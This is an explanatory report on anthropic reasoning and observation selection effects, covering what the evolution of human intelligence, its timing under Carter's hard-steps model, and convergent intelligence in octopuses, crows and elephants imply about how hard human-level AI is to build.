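# Observation selection effects in judging the difficulty of AI from human evolution

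## What the fact that humans evolved can show about the difficulty of AI

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can only gather evidence from places and histories that contain observers. *Anthropic Bias*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), introduces the idea with a fishing net. If small fish can slip through the net, a catch of a hundred fish all longer than six inches doesn't show that the pond has no small ones. The need for an observer filters evidence in a similar way, and philosophers call the attempt to correct for this anthropic reasoning.

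Observation selection effects complicate one popular way of judging how hard it is to build human-level AI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or planning, so engineers, who have both, can produce it too. But anyone who makes this argument lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, and would do so even if that required luck so rare that intelligence evolved on almost no other planet.

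### The evolutionary argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Moravec thought the evolution of intelligent animals should likewise give engineers confidence that they could soon produce intelligence themselves. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers put the reasoning as a short deduction: evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles; if evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long; therefore, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

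Nearly all the weight rests on the "if". Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break it into smaller pieces, in what they call the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If that is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
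4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

It follows that engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before too long.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and the paper accepts premise 4. Two claims remain, one about evolution and one about engineers, and neither supports the other.

Premise 3, the claim about engineers, requires some reason to think that people search for designs at least tolerably well compared with natural selection. The usual reason is that foresight and theory should beat blind variation, so that evolution's success puts an upper bound on the difficulty. Carl Shulman defends the premise this way in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk. But confidence in engineers must have support independent of the evolutionary argument, or the argument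 is circular. Too much confidence would also make the argument unnecessary. As Shulman and Bostrom note, someone sure enough of the cleverness of AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, whether or not evolution had solved them.

Even if premise 2, the claim about evolution, is false and natural selection produced intelligence only by a freak accident, engineers might still be able to build it because they can plan. Refuting premise 2 would therefore remove one reason for thinking AI is within reach, but it would not show that AI is hard.

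Some people hope to create AI by running an evolutionary search on fast computers. Their argument replaces premise 3 with a claim about computing power, but it still relies on premise 2. If evolution needed a vast number of planets to produce intelligence once, a faithful rerun would have to simulate a vast number of planets, which would take correspondingly more computing power.

### The selection effect

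Premise 2 is open to doubt. Four billion years of evolution on Earth produced sonar, photosynthesis, flight and human intelligence. Shulman says in the slides that a naive engineer might look at that list and suppose that sonar and AI are about equally difficult.

The inference is reasonable for sonar, because people would still be here to notice its absence if bats had never evolved it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation appears on 1% of the planets that have observers like us or on all of them. Finding it on Earth had a 1% chance under the first hypothesis and was certain under the second, so the odds move to 100 to 1 in favour of the second.

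No such test is possible for intelligence, because without it nobody would exist to find it missing. The same is true of everything that intelligence required in order to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom list nervous systems, complex cells and the origin of life among the things whose rarity a selection effect might hide, along with the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics.

They illustrate the problem with two scenarios. In *Non-hard Intelligence*, there are many simple, easily found algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains. Most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In *Hard Intelligence*, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. These are extremes, and many possibilities lie between them. In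 either scenario, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

More testimony of the same kind would not help. Bostrom imagines a telepath who can ask every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligence evolved on its planet. All of them would say yes, because a planet where intelligence did not evolve has no one to ask. The telepath would therefore learn nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, unless the number of replies is informative.

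Some philosophers disagree. Bostrom cites Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White for the view that we need to explain why intelligence evolved on *this* planet, where "this planet" means Earth regardless of what happened on it. On that reading, the fact that intelligence evolved here does favour easy evolution, because easy evolution makes success on any given planet more likely. Bostrom rejects the reading, which does seem to assume wrongly that someone singled Earth out before checking whether intelligence had evolved there. People exist only where evolution succeeded, so they could never have used "this planet" to refer to one where it failed.

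Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) addresses the same problem as part of a study of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that uses its intelligence to improve its own design would get enough improvement back to keep the process going. He compares this to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction grows if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one further neutron. An AI above the corresponding threshold could improve itself repeatedly, in what the statistician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion.

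There were no such AIs to measure, so Yudkowsky looked for other evidence of how much harder it becomes to improve cognition as minds get better, including the human fossil record. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. This suggests that improvements do not become sharply harder near the human level.

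But the suggestion holds only if the fossil record is a fair sample of what evolution does. Section 3.8 of the paper raises the possibility that intelligence might be incredibly difficult to evolve, with nobody around to notice on all the planets where it fails. Such a selection effect could spoil both Chalmers's inference about whether human-level intelligence is within reach and Yudkowsky's about whether the slope leading up to it is as gentle as it looks. Yudkowsky argued that correcting for the effect changes little about the most recent stretch of the record, because a very improbable step is unlikely to fit into so short a time, and that anthropic arguments mostly provide no detailed guidance about an intelligence explosion.

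### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

We need a rule for treating one's own existence as evidence before we can judge how much the fact that humans evolved shows about the difficulty of AI. Philosophers have proposed two leading rules, which conflict with each other.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the set of observers you assume you could have been, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. SSA does not specify which set to use.

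The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" as shorthand for SSA with this rule added, and this report does the same.

In their example, God's Coin Toss, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads? How likely is it once you learn that your room is among the first ten?

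A little notation makes the answers easy to compare. For each possible world, let N be the number of observers in your reference class and n the number whose situation looks exactly like yours. Then

- under SSA, the weight of a world is its prior probability × n/N;
- under SIA, the weight of a world is its prior probability × N × n/N, which is just its prior probability × n.

Before you learn your room number, everyone is in the same position as you, so n equals N. Under SSA, both worlds keep their prior weight, so the odds are even. Under SIA, the weights are 10 for heads and 1,000 for tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

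Now suppose you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Ten people are in those rooms whichever way the coin fell, so n is 10 in both worlds. Under SSA, the factor is 10/10 for heads and 10/1,000 for tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101, or about 99%. Under SIA, the weights are 10 and 10, so the odds return to even. The discovery shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100 under both rules, but the rules start from different odds.

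The notation also shows why the choice of reference class is a problem only for SSA. N cancels under SIA, provided the reference class includes everyone whose situation looks like yours, but N remains in the formula under SSA. If your reference class contained only people who had discovered that they were in the first ten rooms, N would be 10 in both worlds, and SSA would leave you at even odds.

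### What our existence shows under SSA

If the reference class is evolved civilisations and the evidence is only that intelligence evolved on one's own planet, every member of the class has that evidence under both Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence. So n/N is 1 in both scenarios, and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. The naive inference gets its strength from treating Earth as a random draw from all planets with life. Under that assumption, the success of evolution here would count against Hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000.

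The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If the class includes animals that will never wonder about their origins, human-level observers are a vanishingly small share of it under Hard Intelligence, much smaller than under Non-hard Intelligence. Our existence would then be strong evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. The argument for the narrower class is that only a creature able to ask about its origins can be the one asking. This is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that does not follow from SSA.

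Bostrom points out that the evidence fails to separate two hypotheses only if intelligent life would have evolved *somewhere* under both. Hard Intelligence does not meet this condition if the universe holds 10^22 planets with life, a generous figure of the order of common estimates for the number of stars in the observable universe. With odds of 1 in 10^1000 on each planet, the expected number of civilisations is 10^22 × 10^-1000, or 10^-978, so there would almost certainly be none. In a universe of that size, the existence of even one civilisation all but refutes Hard Intelligence, without assuming SIA.

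The selection effect can therefore hide low odds of intelligence evolving only if the universe is large enough. With 10^22 living planets, it can hide odds of about 1 in 10^22, but not much lower. Odds of 1 in 10^20 would already defeat premise 2, since there would be about a hundred civilisations, each the product of extreme luck. The effect could hide odds of 1 in 10^1000 only if the universe were infinite or vastly larger than the part we can see. Cosmologists take such universes seriously, and Shulman and Bostrom discuss them in a footnote, but nobody knows whether we live in one.

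Suppose the two scenarios start with even odds and there is, independently, a 10% chance that the universe is vast enough. Our existence rules out only the combination of Hard Intelligence and a small universe, so the probability of Hard Intelligence falls from 50% to 1 in 11, about 9%. If the chance of a vast universe is 50%, the probability falls only to a third. So under SSA, the fact that we evolved is some evidence against extreme hardness, but how much depends on how likely the universe is to be vast enough.

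### What it shows under SIA

Under SIA, the same fact is overwhelming evidence for Non-hard Intelligence. For a given number of living planets, Non-hard Intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many observers in our position, so the odds shift towards it by that factor. Ordinary evidence can hardly offset this. If everything else we knew made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 in favour of Non-hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom remark that an SIA user should then gladly bet ten billion dollars against a single cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

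Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our evidence suggests that intelligence is moderately difficult to evolve, rather than extremely easy. It typically takes several billion years, and success is fairly reliable but not guaranteed. This is because SIA favours a hypothesis only for predicting observers whose evidence matches ours, and our evidence includes having arrived late, on a planet about 4.5 billion years old. If intelligence typically appeared early, there would be more civilisations but fewer with a history like ours.

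We also see no aliens. If intelligent life were common nearby, it might have settled Earth before humans could evolve, or made itself visible. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. Under SIA, the obstacle most likely comes after the evolution of intelligence, because a universe full of civilisations that never travel to other stars contains many observers who see no aliens. Even if an explanation of this kind, such as that interstellar travel is impossible, starts with a credence of only 0.1%, it ends up taking most of the probability from the idea that intelligence is rare.

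This is a problem for using SIA as a general argument for powerful AI. Katja Grace, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, has pointed out that advanced AI should be good at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel. If such barriers explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations, SIA should lower our confidence that AI could overcome them.

Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make Grace's point irrelevant. If computers can run conscious simulations of people, simulated observers with our experiences could vastly outnumber biological ones, and SIA turns even a slight credence that we are simulated into near certainty. The number of observers like us would then depend mostly on how much computing material advanced civilisations control. Once they have claimed most of it, making intelligence still easier to evolve adds almost no observers. So SIA is compatible with intelligence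 evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system, but not so rarely that most of the material goes unclaimed, and the probability of Hard Intelligence remains negligible. The simulation argument also directly favours the feasibility of AI, since advanced AI would make such large simulated populations easier to create.

### Objections and alternatives

Many people will feel that this reasoning has gone wrong, because how often intelligence evolves looks like a question for biologists, yet an SIA user can settle it without collecting any data. In the slides, Shulman calls this "almost an a priori argument" that outweighs most starting opinions almost regardless of the data.

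Bostrom illustrates the problem with a well-known thought experiment, the Presumptuous Philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother with an experiment to decide between two cosmological theories because one of them contains vastly more observers. The problem is worse if the world might be infinite, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, anyone who uses SIA and gives a positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. In such a world both scenarios can contain infinitely many civilisations, and the factor of 10^1000 is meaningless without a way of comparing infinities, such as counting observers per unit of volume.

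Defenders of SIA can reply that they already accept similar conclusions elsewhere, and that an argument isn't bad just because it is powerful. Intuition also supports them, as Shulman illustrates with a radio show whose host flips a coin, then calls one random phone number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. If existing is like getting the call, SIA is correct. But you had a phone however the coin landed, whereas you weren't already there as a candidate for existence, and most of the dispute is about whether that difference matters.

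Readers also don't have to be certain of SIA. Suppose someone splits their belief evenly between SIA and SSA, and SSA gives Hard Intelligence a probability of one third. Since SIA puts that probability near zero, a simple average gives about one sixth. The odds against Hard Intelligence remain astronomical only for someone whose confidence in SIA is similarly extreme.

Some people would rather use neither rule. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* presents a case that designing AI may be computationally intractable, and that evolution succeeded only because even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere in an infinite universe. After a reader pointed out Shulman and Bostrom's paper, the writer added a note admitting that the post's treatment of anthropics was oversimplified and hoping to redo it with updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent picks the policy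 that works best across all the situations it might be in, without updating on the one it finds itself in.

The post contains no such analysis, but God's Coin Toss gives an idea of what would change. Suppose everyone who wakes in a room bets a dollar on tails at even odds. The group wins $1,000 on tails and loses $10 on heads, so someone who cares about total winnings should bet as if tails were 100 times as likely, as under SIA. Someone who cares about the average per person stands to win or lose one dollar and is indifferent, as under SSA. The disagreement is now about what to care about rather than about probabilities. That may be progress, but it doesn't show how hard intelligence is to evolve.

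A commenter on a forum summary of the paper proposed a simpler approach, which is to drop both rules and condition on the information. This means starting with probabilities over models of how evolution works, then asking how well each model predicts that a draw from the planets with human-level intelligence would return a planet like Earth. This looks very much like SSA with evolved civilisations as the reference class, which Shulman labels "SSA-civs". The choice of reference class becomes the choice of what to draw from. Still, the proposal helps identify the right evidence. Every planet in the draw has intelligence on it, so that fact can't distinguish between the models, but the planets will differ in how late intelligence arose and in what their other animals can do.

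## What the timing of evolution shows

Intelligence evolved late in Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom put that period at about 5.5 billion years, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain before the brightening Sun evaporates the oceans, so humans appeared about four fifths of the way through. Civilisations elsewhere may have arisen much earlier in their planets' habitable periods. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), when we evolved can therefore be evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, even though the bare fact that we evolved may not be.

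An early date for the evolution of intelligence would have been easy to interpret. Shulman considers the case where intelligence arises in the first 1% of the habitable period, which is likely if intelligence evolves very easily and very unlikely if it is hard to evolve. Intelligence didn't arise that early, so it is probably not very easy to evolve. It is much less clear whether our late arrival also shows that intelligence is rare.

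### Carter's argument

In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the physicist Brandon Carter (1983) argued that the timing of evolution is evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and astronomers expected the Sun to burn steadily for about 10 billion. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while the Sun burns slowly because gravity is weak, so there is no obvious reason for the two timescales to be so close.

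Carter considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely.

- If the average is much shorter than the habitable period, most civilisations should arise early. Ours did not.
- If the average is about the same as the habitable period, our date is unsurprising, but two unrelated timescales happen to match.
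- If the average is much longer, most planets never produce a civilisation. The exceptions have to beat the deadline, but nothing favours beating it by a wide margin, so they usually arrive a good part of the way through.

He preferred the last explanation, which implies that civilisations are very rare.

The argument needs a very broad prior over waiting times. Carter thought that nobody knew enough biology to say whether evolution should typically need far less time than the Sun allows or far more. Suppose you spread your belief evenly over the powers of ten from 10^5 to 10^25 years. Only one of these twenty factors of ten, from 1 billion to 10 billion years, roughly matches the habitable period. Our late arrival all but eliminates the four below it. Of the sixteen that remain, fifteen lie above it, so about 94% of your belief now favours waits longer than 10 billion years. But if your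 prior had stopped at 10^11 years, the split would be even. (This is rough, because it treats all the surviving possibilities as fitting our date equally well.)

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) modelled four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They spread their prior for the expected time of each transition evenly over the powers of ten, from a few minutes, about as fast as bacteria can divide, to 10^19 years. Under this prior, there was an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it is habitable. After they accounted for the dates of the transitions on Earth and the selection effect, that probability fell to 0.03%. The probability that the chance is below 1 in 10^24 rose from 29% to 89%.

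The dates of the evolutionary transitions mostly rule out fast rates. They fit an expected wait of a trillion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, so only the prior can favor one over the other. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how restrictive a prior would have to be to avoid their conclusion. With three transitions, it would have to cap each expected wait at about 40 billion years to leave even 10% of its weight on rates that give intelligence better than a 10% chance. They find such a cap unreasonable, because a transition might depend on a precise combination of rare events. An understanding of how complex cells arose might justify a cap, but the justification would have to come from biology rather than from the dates.

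### Why hard steps look alike

A hard step is a necessary evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used a lock-picking example to show why we can't tell how hard each step was from how long it took.

You have an hour to open five locks, in order, by trial and error. The easiest takes a hundredth of an hour on average and the hardest takes a hundred hours. You nearly always run out of time. Hanson calculated how long each lock takes in the cases where you open all five.

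| | Expected time with no deadline (hours) | Average time when all five open within the hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Lock 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Lock 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Lock 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Lock 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| Lock 5 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | – | 0.24 |

The two easy locks take about their usual time. The last two take the same time as each other, although one is ten times harder.

This happens because a hard lock is about as likely to open in one minute of the hour as in any other. The 100-hour lock is ten times less likely than the 10-hour lock to open in the first minute, and the same is true of the fortieth, so extra difficulty makes successes rarer without changing when in the hour they tend to happen.

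The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose a planet is habitable for a period T, and evolution there must complete n hard steps in a fixed order. Once the earlier steps have happened, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time. The probability density for a wait of length t is then λᵢe^(−λᵢt). For a hard step, λᵢt stays small throughout the habitable period, so this density is almost exactly λᵢ. The density for a whole sequence of waits is therefore about λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ. This doesn't depend on how long the waits are, so every sequence that fits into T is about equally likely.

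Three results follow.

- The sequences that fit into T fill a volume of Tⁿ/n!, so the chance of success is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!. It grows as Tⁿ. With five hard steps, doubling the habitable period makes success 32 times as likely.
- Among planets that succeed, the chance of having finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ.
- The dates of the steps behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which are the n waits and the time left over. No piece is special, so each averages T/(n + 1).

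The pieces are equal only on average, and in any one history they vary a lot, as they would if you threw five darts at a ruler. The result also holds when there is more than one route to intelligence. Hanson's post *New Hard Steps Results* describes how the statistician David Aldous extended it to branching trees of possible paths.

### How many hard steps there could have been

We can estimate n, the number of hard steps in our evolution, from how much habitable time Earth has left. It has 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, or one fifth, which is the average fraction left over when there are four hard steps.

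By the second result, the chance of finishing n hard steps as early as we did is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is about 21%, which matches a calculation by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. For twelve steps it is 7%, and for a hundred it is about 2 in 10 billion. Shulman's slides give a range of "0–7 hard steps", but an outcome with a 21% chance is not much evidence against seven. The timing does rule out hundreds of steps.

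Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily. The low number surprised him, since the fossil record seemed to show dozens of important advances. He thought that either Earth would become uninhabitable sooner than he had assumed, or most of the advances were easy or unnecessary. Climate models later lowered the estimate of Earth's remaining habitable time to about a billion years, and Carter raised his estimate of the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

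Ruling out hundreds of hard steps helps the evolutionary argument, because one way for intelligence to be extremely hard to evolve is for brains to need a long series of improbable inventions, with Earth lucky at every stage. If there were a thousand such steps, each taking 100 million years on average, the whole series would normally take 100 billion years. The few planets that finished in time would have about 6 million years to spare on average, whereas Earth has more than a billion.

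But a small number of hard steps can make intelligence extremely rare. Among planets where a single hard step succeeds, its timing is nearly the same whether it succeeds on one planet in ten or one in 10^1000. The dates can therefore rule out only those versions of Hard Intelligence that spread the difficulty over many steps, so they can't refute Hard Intelligence itself.

### The recent past

In judging the difficulty of AI, when the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were. Engineers already have computers, as Shulman points out, so they don't need to reinvent multicellular life. A hard step in the evolution of brains would be a stronger reason to think AI is difficult.

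Suppose there were five hard steps. The chance that a given step's wait was x or less is 1 − (1 − x/T)⁵.

- For 6 million years, roughly the time since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, this is about 0.5%.
- For 50 million years, Yudkowsky's figure for the time since our ancestors were like mice, it is about 4.5%.
- The chance that two successive waits both fit into the same 6 million years is about 10 × (6/5,500)², or roughly 1 in 80,000.

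Each of these is the chance that the entire wait for a step, counted from the previous hard step, fits into the period, which is different from the chance that the step finished in the period. Carter's two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". If the second is right, animals may have been able to make that breakthrough for hundreds of millions of years before one lineage did. Its recent date would then be unsurprising, because observers should appear soon after the last hard step, when no slow steps remain.

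One hard step could easily have finished since the split from chimpanzees. For a second to have finished as well, its entire wait must have fit into 6 million years, which has a chance of about 0.5%. With a third, the chance falls to 1 in 80,000. This supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. Hanson suggested the same limit for the last hundred million years, but the case for that is weaker because, with five hard steps, a given wait would fit into that period about 9% of the time.

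Yudkowsky went further, arguing that so little time separates *Australopithecus* from modern humans that a hard step between them is implausible, and that even the 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans probably didn't contain one. On this view, evolving humans from those ancestors was about as hard as it looks, and any hidden difficulty came earlier, perhaps between spiders and lizards. For AI, this would mean that a mysterious barrier is most likely below the level of a mouse, and that once past it, progress to the human level could be easy. Yudkowsky had little confidence in this advice, and added that a step that is hard for evolution, such as making wheels, need not be hard for engineers.

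Yudkowsky's argument works only if the wait for the step began with the mouse-like ancestors. If the common ancestor of mammals and birds, about 300 million years ago, could already have taken the step, the relevant chance is 24% rather than 4.5%. The argument therefore does not count against a step that many kinds of animals had long been failing to take. Shulman and Bostrom's more cautious conclusion fits the numbers better and leaves more room for Hard Intelligence, which requires only one such step.

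All of these percentages are likelihoods, meaning the chance of seeing such dates if a hypothesis is true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a linguist is 99% sure, before considering the dates, that there were two hard steps after the split from chimpanzees. If the alternative is that the second step was bound to be quick, a likelihood of 0.5% reduces the linguist's confidence to about 35%. The reduction is smaller if the alternative is a fairly slow step. A step that takes 100 million years on average would fit into 6 million years about 6% of the time, so the dates are about 11 times as likely with such a step as with a hard one.

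### Dead ends and extinctions

The model assumes that evolution can keep trying until a planet's time runs out, but some failures may be permanent. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, that few of the possible designs can scale up to human-level intelligence, and that the first design to appear occupies the niches any rival would need. If one design in a million can scale, 999,999 planets in a million never evolve human-level intelligence, and the remaining one does so on an ordinary timeline. If only one design in 10^1000 can scale, this is Hard Intelligence, but a successful planet's timeline still wouldn't reveal the difficulty.

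This possibility matters for AI because the difficulty would lie in the design of brains. Engineers could run into dead ends too, though Shulman and Bostrom note that people are better than evolution at abandoning a design and starting again.

The model also assumes that completed steps are permanent, but an asteroid could undo one by wiping out every species that has taken it. Suppose catastrophes undo the latest hard step about once every 100 million years. On a planet where evolution succeeds, the next step has to happen before a catastrophe strikes, so the wait averages about 100 million years at most, however hard that step is. The chance that the wait is 6 million years or less is then about 6% instead of 0.5%. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include such setbacks.

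Hard steps could therefore cluster together, and the simple model would undercount them. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. Intelligence is most likely to evolve on planets that happen to have long periods without catastrophes, which give hard steps more time to occur, or disasters that spare the lineages that lead to intelligence.

### Were there any hard steps?

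Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if intelligence evolves easily. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth scientists can think of several reasons, the main one being oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere contained almost no oxygen, which complex cells and animals need. Oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. By one set of estimates, people need at least half of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs almost 90%. If so, the period in which a human civilisation could exist began about 400 million years ago and will last for another billion years or so. Humans would then have arrived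 a little over a quarter of the way through it, rather than late, which removes Carter's coincidence.

The usual candidates for hard steps seem to have happened only once, which supporters of the idea can cite in its favour. Mills and colleagues answer that later extinctions may have erased other instances, or that the first lineage to succeed may have crowded out its rivals. Their example is *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired the ability to photosynthesise about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species, and if these had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

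The spacing of the candidate steps doesn't show whether the hard-steps model is right either. Mills and colleagues list five candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, close to the model's average of 0.92 billion for five steps, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They accept that this makes the model more plausible. But random points on a line usually have much more uneven gaps, so the evenness itself doesn't support the model. Some writers also use spacing to decide which events belong on the list.

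Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of the oxygen explanation. They assumed that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, and that intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This makes both transitions look much quicker and fast rates more probable, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance. As before, this result depends on a prior that gives substantial weight to extremely long waits. The test shows that late oxygen doesn't rule out hard steps, but it is not independent evidence for them.

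Mills and colleagues don't claim to have falsified the model. Their alternative requires the environmental changes to have been likely, and nobody knows whether Earth's oxygen rose at a typical speed for planets with life. If the rise was a fluke, it would be a geological hard step, and intelligence would still be rare. That would refute premise 2 of the evolutionary argument, but it would give little reason to think AI is difficult, because engineers don't need to repeat that step to build AI.

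## What the intelligence of other animals shows

Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but not necessarily in other lineages. Clever animals outside the human line are therefore the same kind of evidence as sonar in bats, which observers also need not find. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), these animals can be evidence against Hard Intelligence even where our own existence is not.

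Suppose a thousand lineages besides ours start with simple nervous systems, and each has the same chance of evolving tool use. If that chance is one in a million, the probability that at least one of them evolves it is about 0.1%. If it is one in a hundred, the probability is more than 99.9%. Finding tool use in at least one of these lineages therefore favours the higher chance by about a thousand to one, however much luck our own ancestors needed.

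Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of the same ability in separate lineages. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our credence that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of our credences in each way it could be hard. Ruling out some of those ways should lower the total.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The earlier an animal's lineage split from the human lineage, the more its intelligence can show about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Anything that evolved before the split may have evolved only once, so the selection effect can still hide how unlikely it was.

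Octopuses are the most distant case, since the last ancestor they share with us was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have, along with memory, visual communication and tool use. Cottier (2026), in *A unique cellular trick may explain octopus intelligence*, describes octopuses that carry coconut shells around as shelters, and one in a German aquarium that short-circuited the electrics by squirting water at an overhead light. Octopuses count against any hypothesis on which evolving a large brain that learns flexibly from a worm's nervous system takes extraordinary luck.

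Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on ways of using them, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Birds have no neocortex, the six-layered outer part of the mammalian brain that scientists long thought necessary for advanced cognition. So crows are evidence against the hypothesis that the neocortex was the lucky invention.

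Elephants are much more closely related to us, with a shared ancestor about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have a sense of number, show signs of empathy and can recognise themselves in a mirror, which puts them roughly level with the non-human great apes. These abilities are evidence against hypotheses that the lucky part of our evolution came late, somewhere between early placental mammals and apes. They are much weaker evidence about earlier steps, because elephants and humans inherited the same basic mammalian brain.

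### How bird and mammal brains develop

The crow case would be weaker if birds and mammals had inherited the circuits behind their intelligence from a common ancestor, since one lucky development could then explain both. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found that circuits in bird brains resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that they were inherited. The anatomist Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes this dispute and three relevant papers published in *Science* in February 2025.

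Much of the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, becomes the neocortex in mammals and clusters of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge in birds. Sensory information takes a similar route through both structures. Some neurons receive it, others combine it, and others send the result to the rest of the brain.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, traced how these circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. To learn when and where each part of the circuit arises, they gave chick embryos at three stages of development a chemical that labels newly formed neurons. They also compared gene activity in single cells from chicks and mice. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive sensory input form first, but in the mouse's neocortex they form after other neurons. The ridge also grows from a part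 of the embryo that in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas for smell. The team concluded that the circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design.

This conclusion assumes that inherited circuits keep the same pattern of development. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that some biologists instead count cells as inherited if they use the same genes, wherever in the embryo they began. The geckos also complicate the conclusion, because they have one circuit that develops like the bird's ridge and another that develops like the mouse's neocortex. Judged by its development, the second circuit could be a sign of shared inheritance.

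In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared cell types across the whole pallium. Their 2024 preprint describes an atlas of 91,829 cells from adult chickens, which they compared with cells from lizards and mice. Birds and the other animals shared most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, had mostly diverged outside the hippocampus and nearby areas. Excitatory neurons from two separate regions of the chicken pallium became more alike late in development, so similar cells can have different origins.

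The remaining paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025), used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely across species, while the match between excitatory neurons varied. Neurons in the mesopallium, a region of the bird pallium, best matched those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

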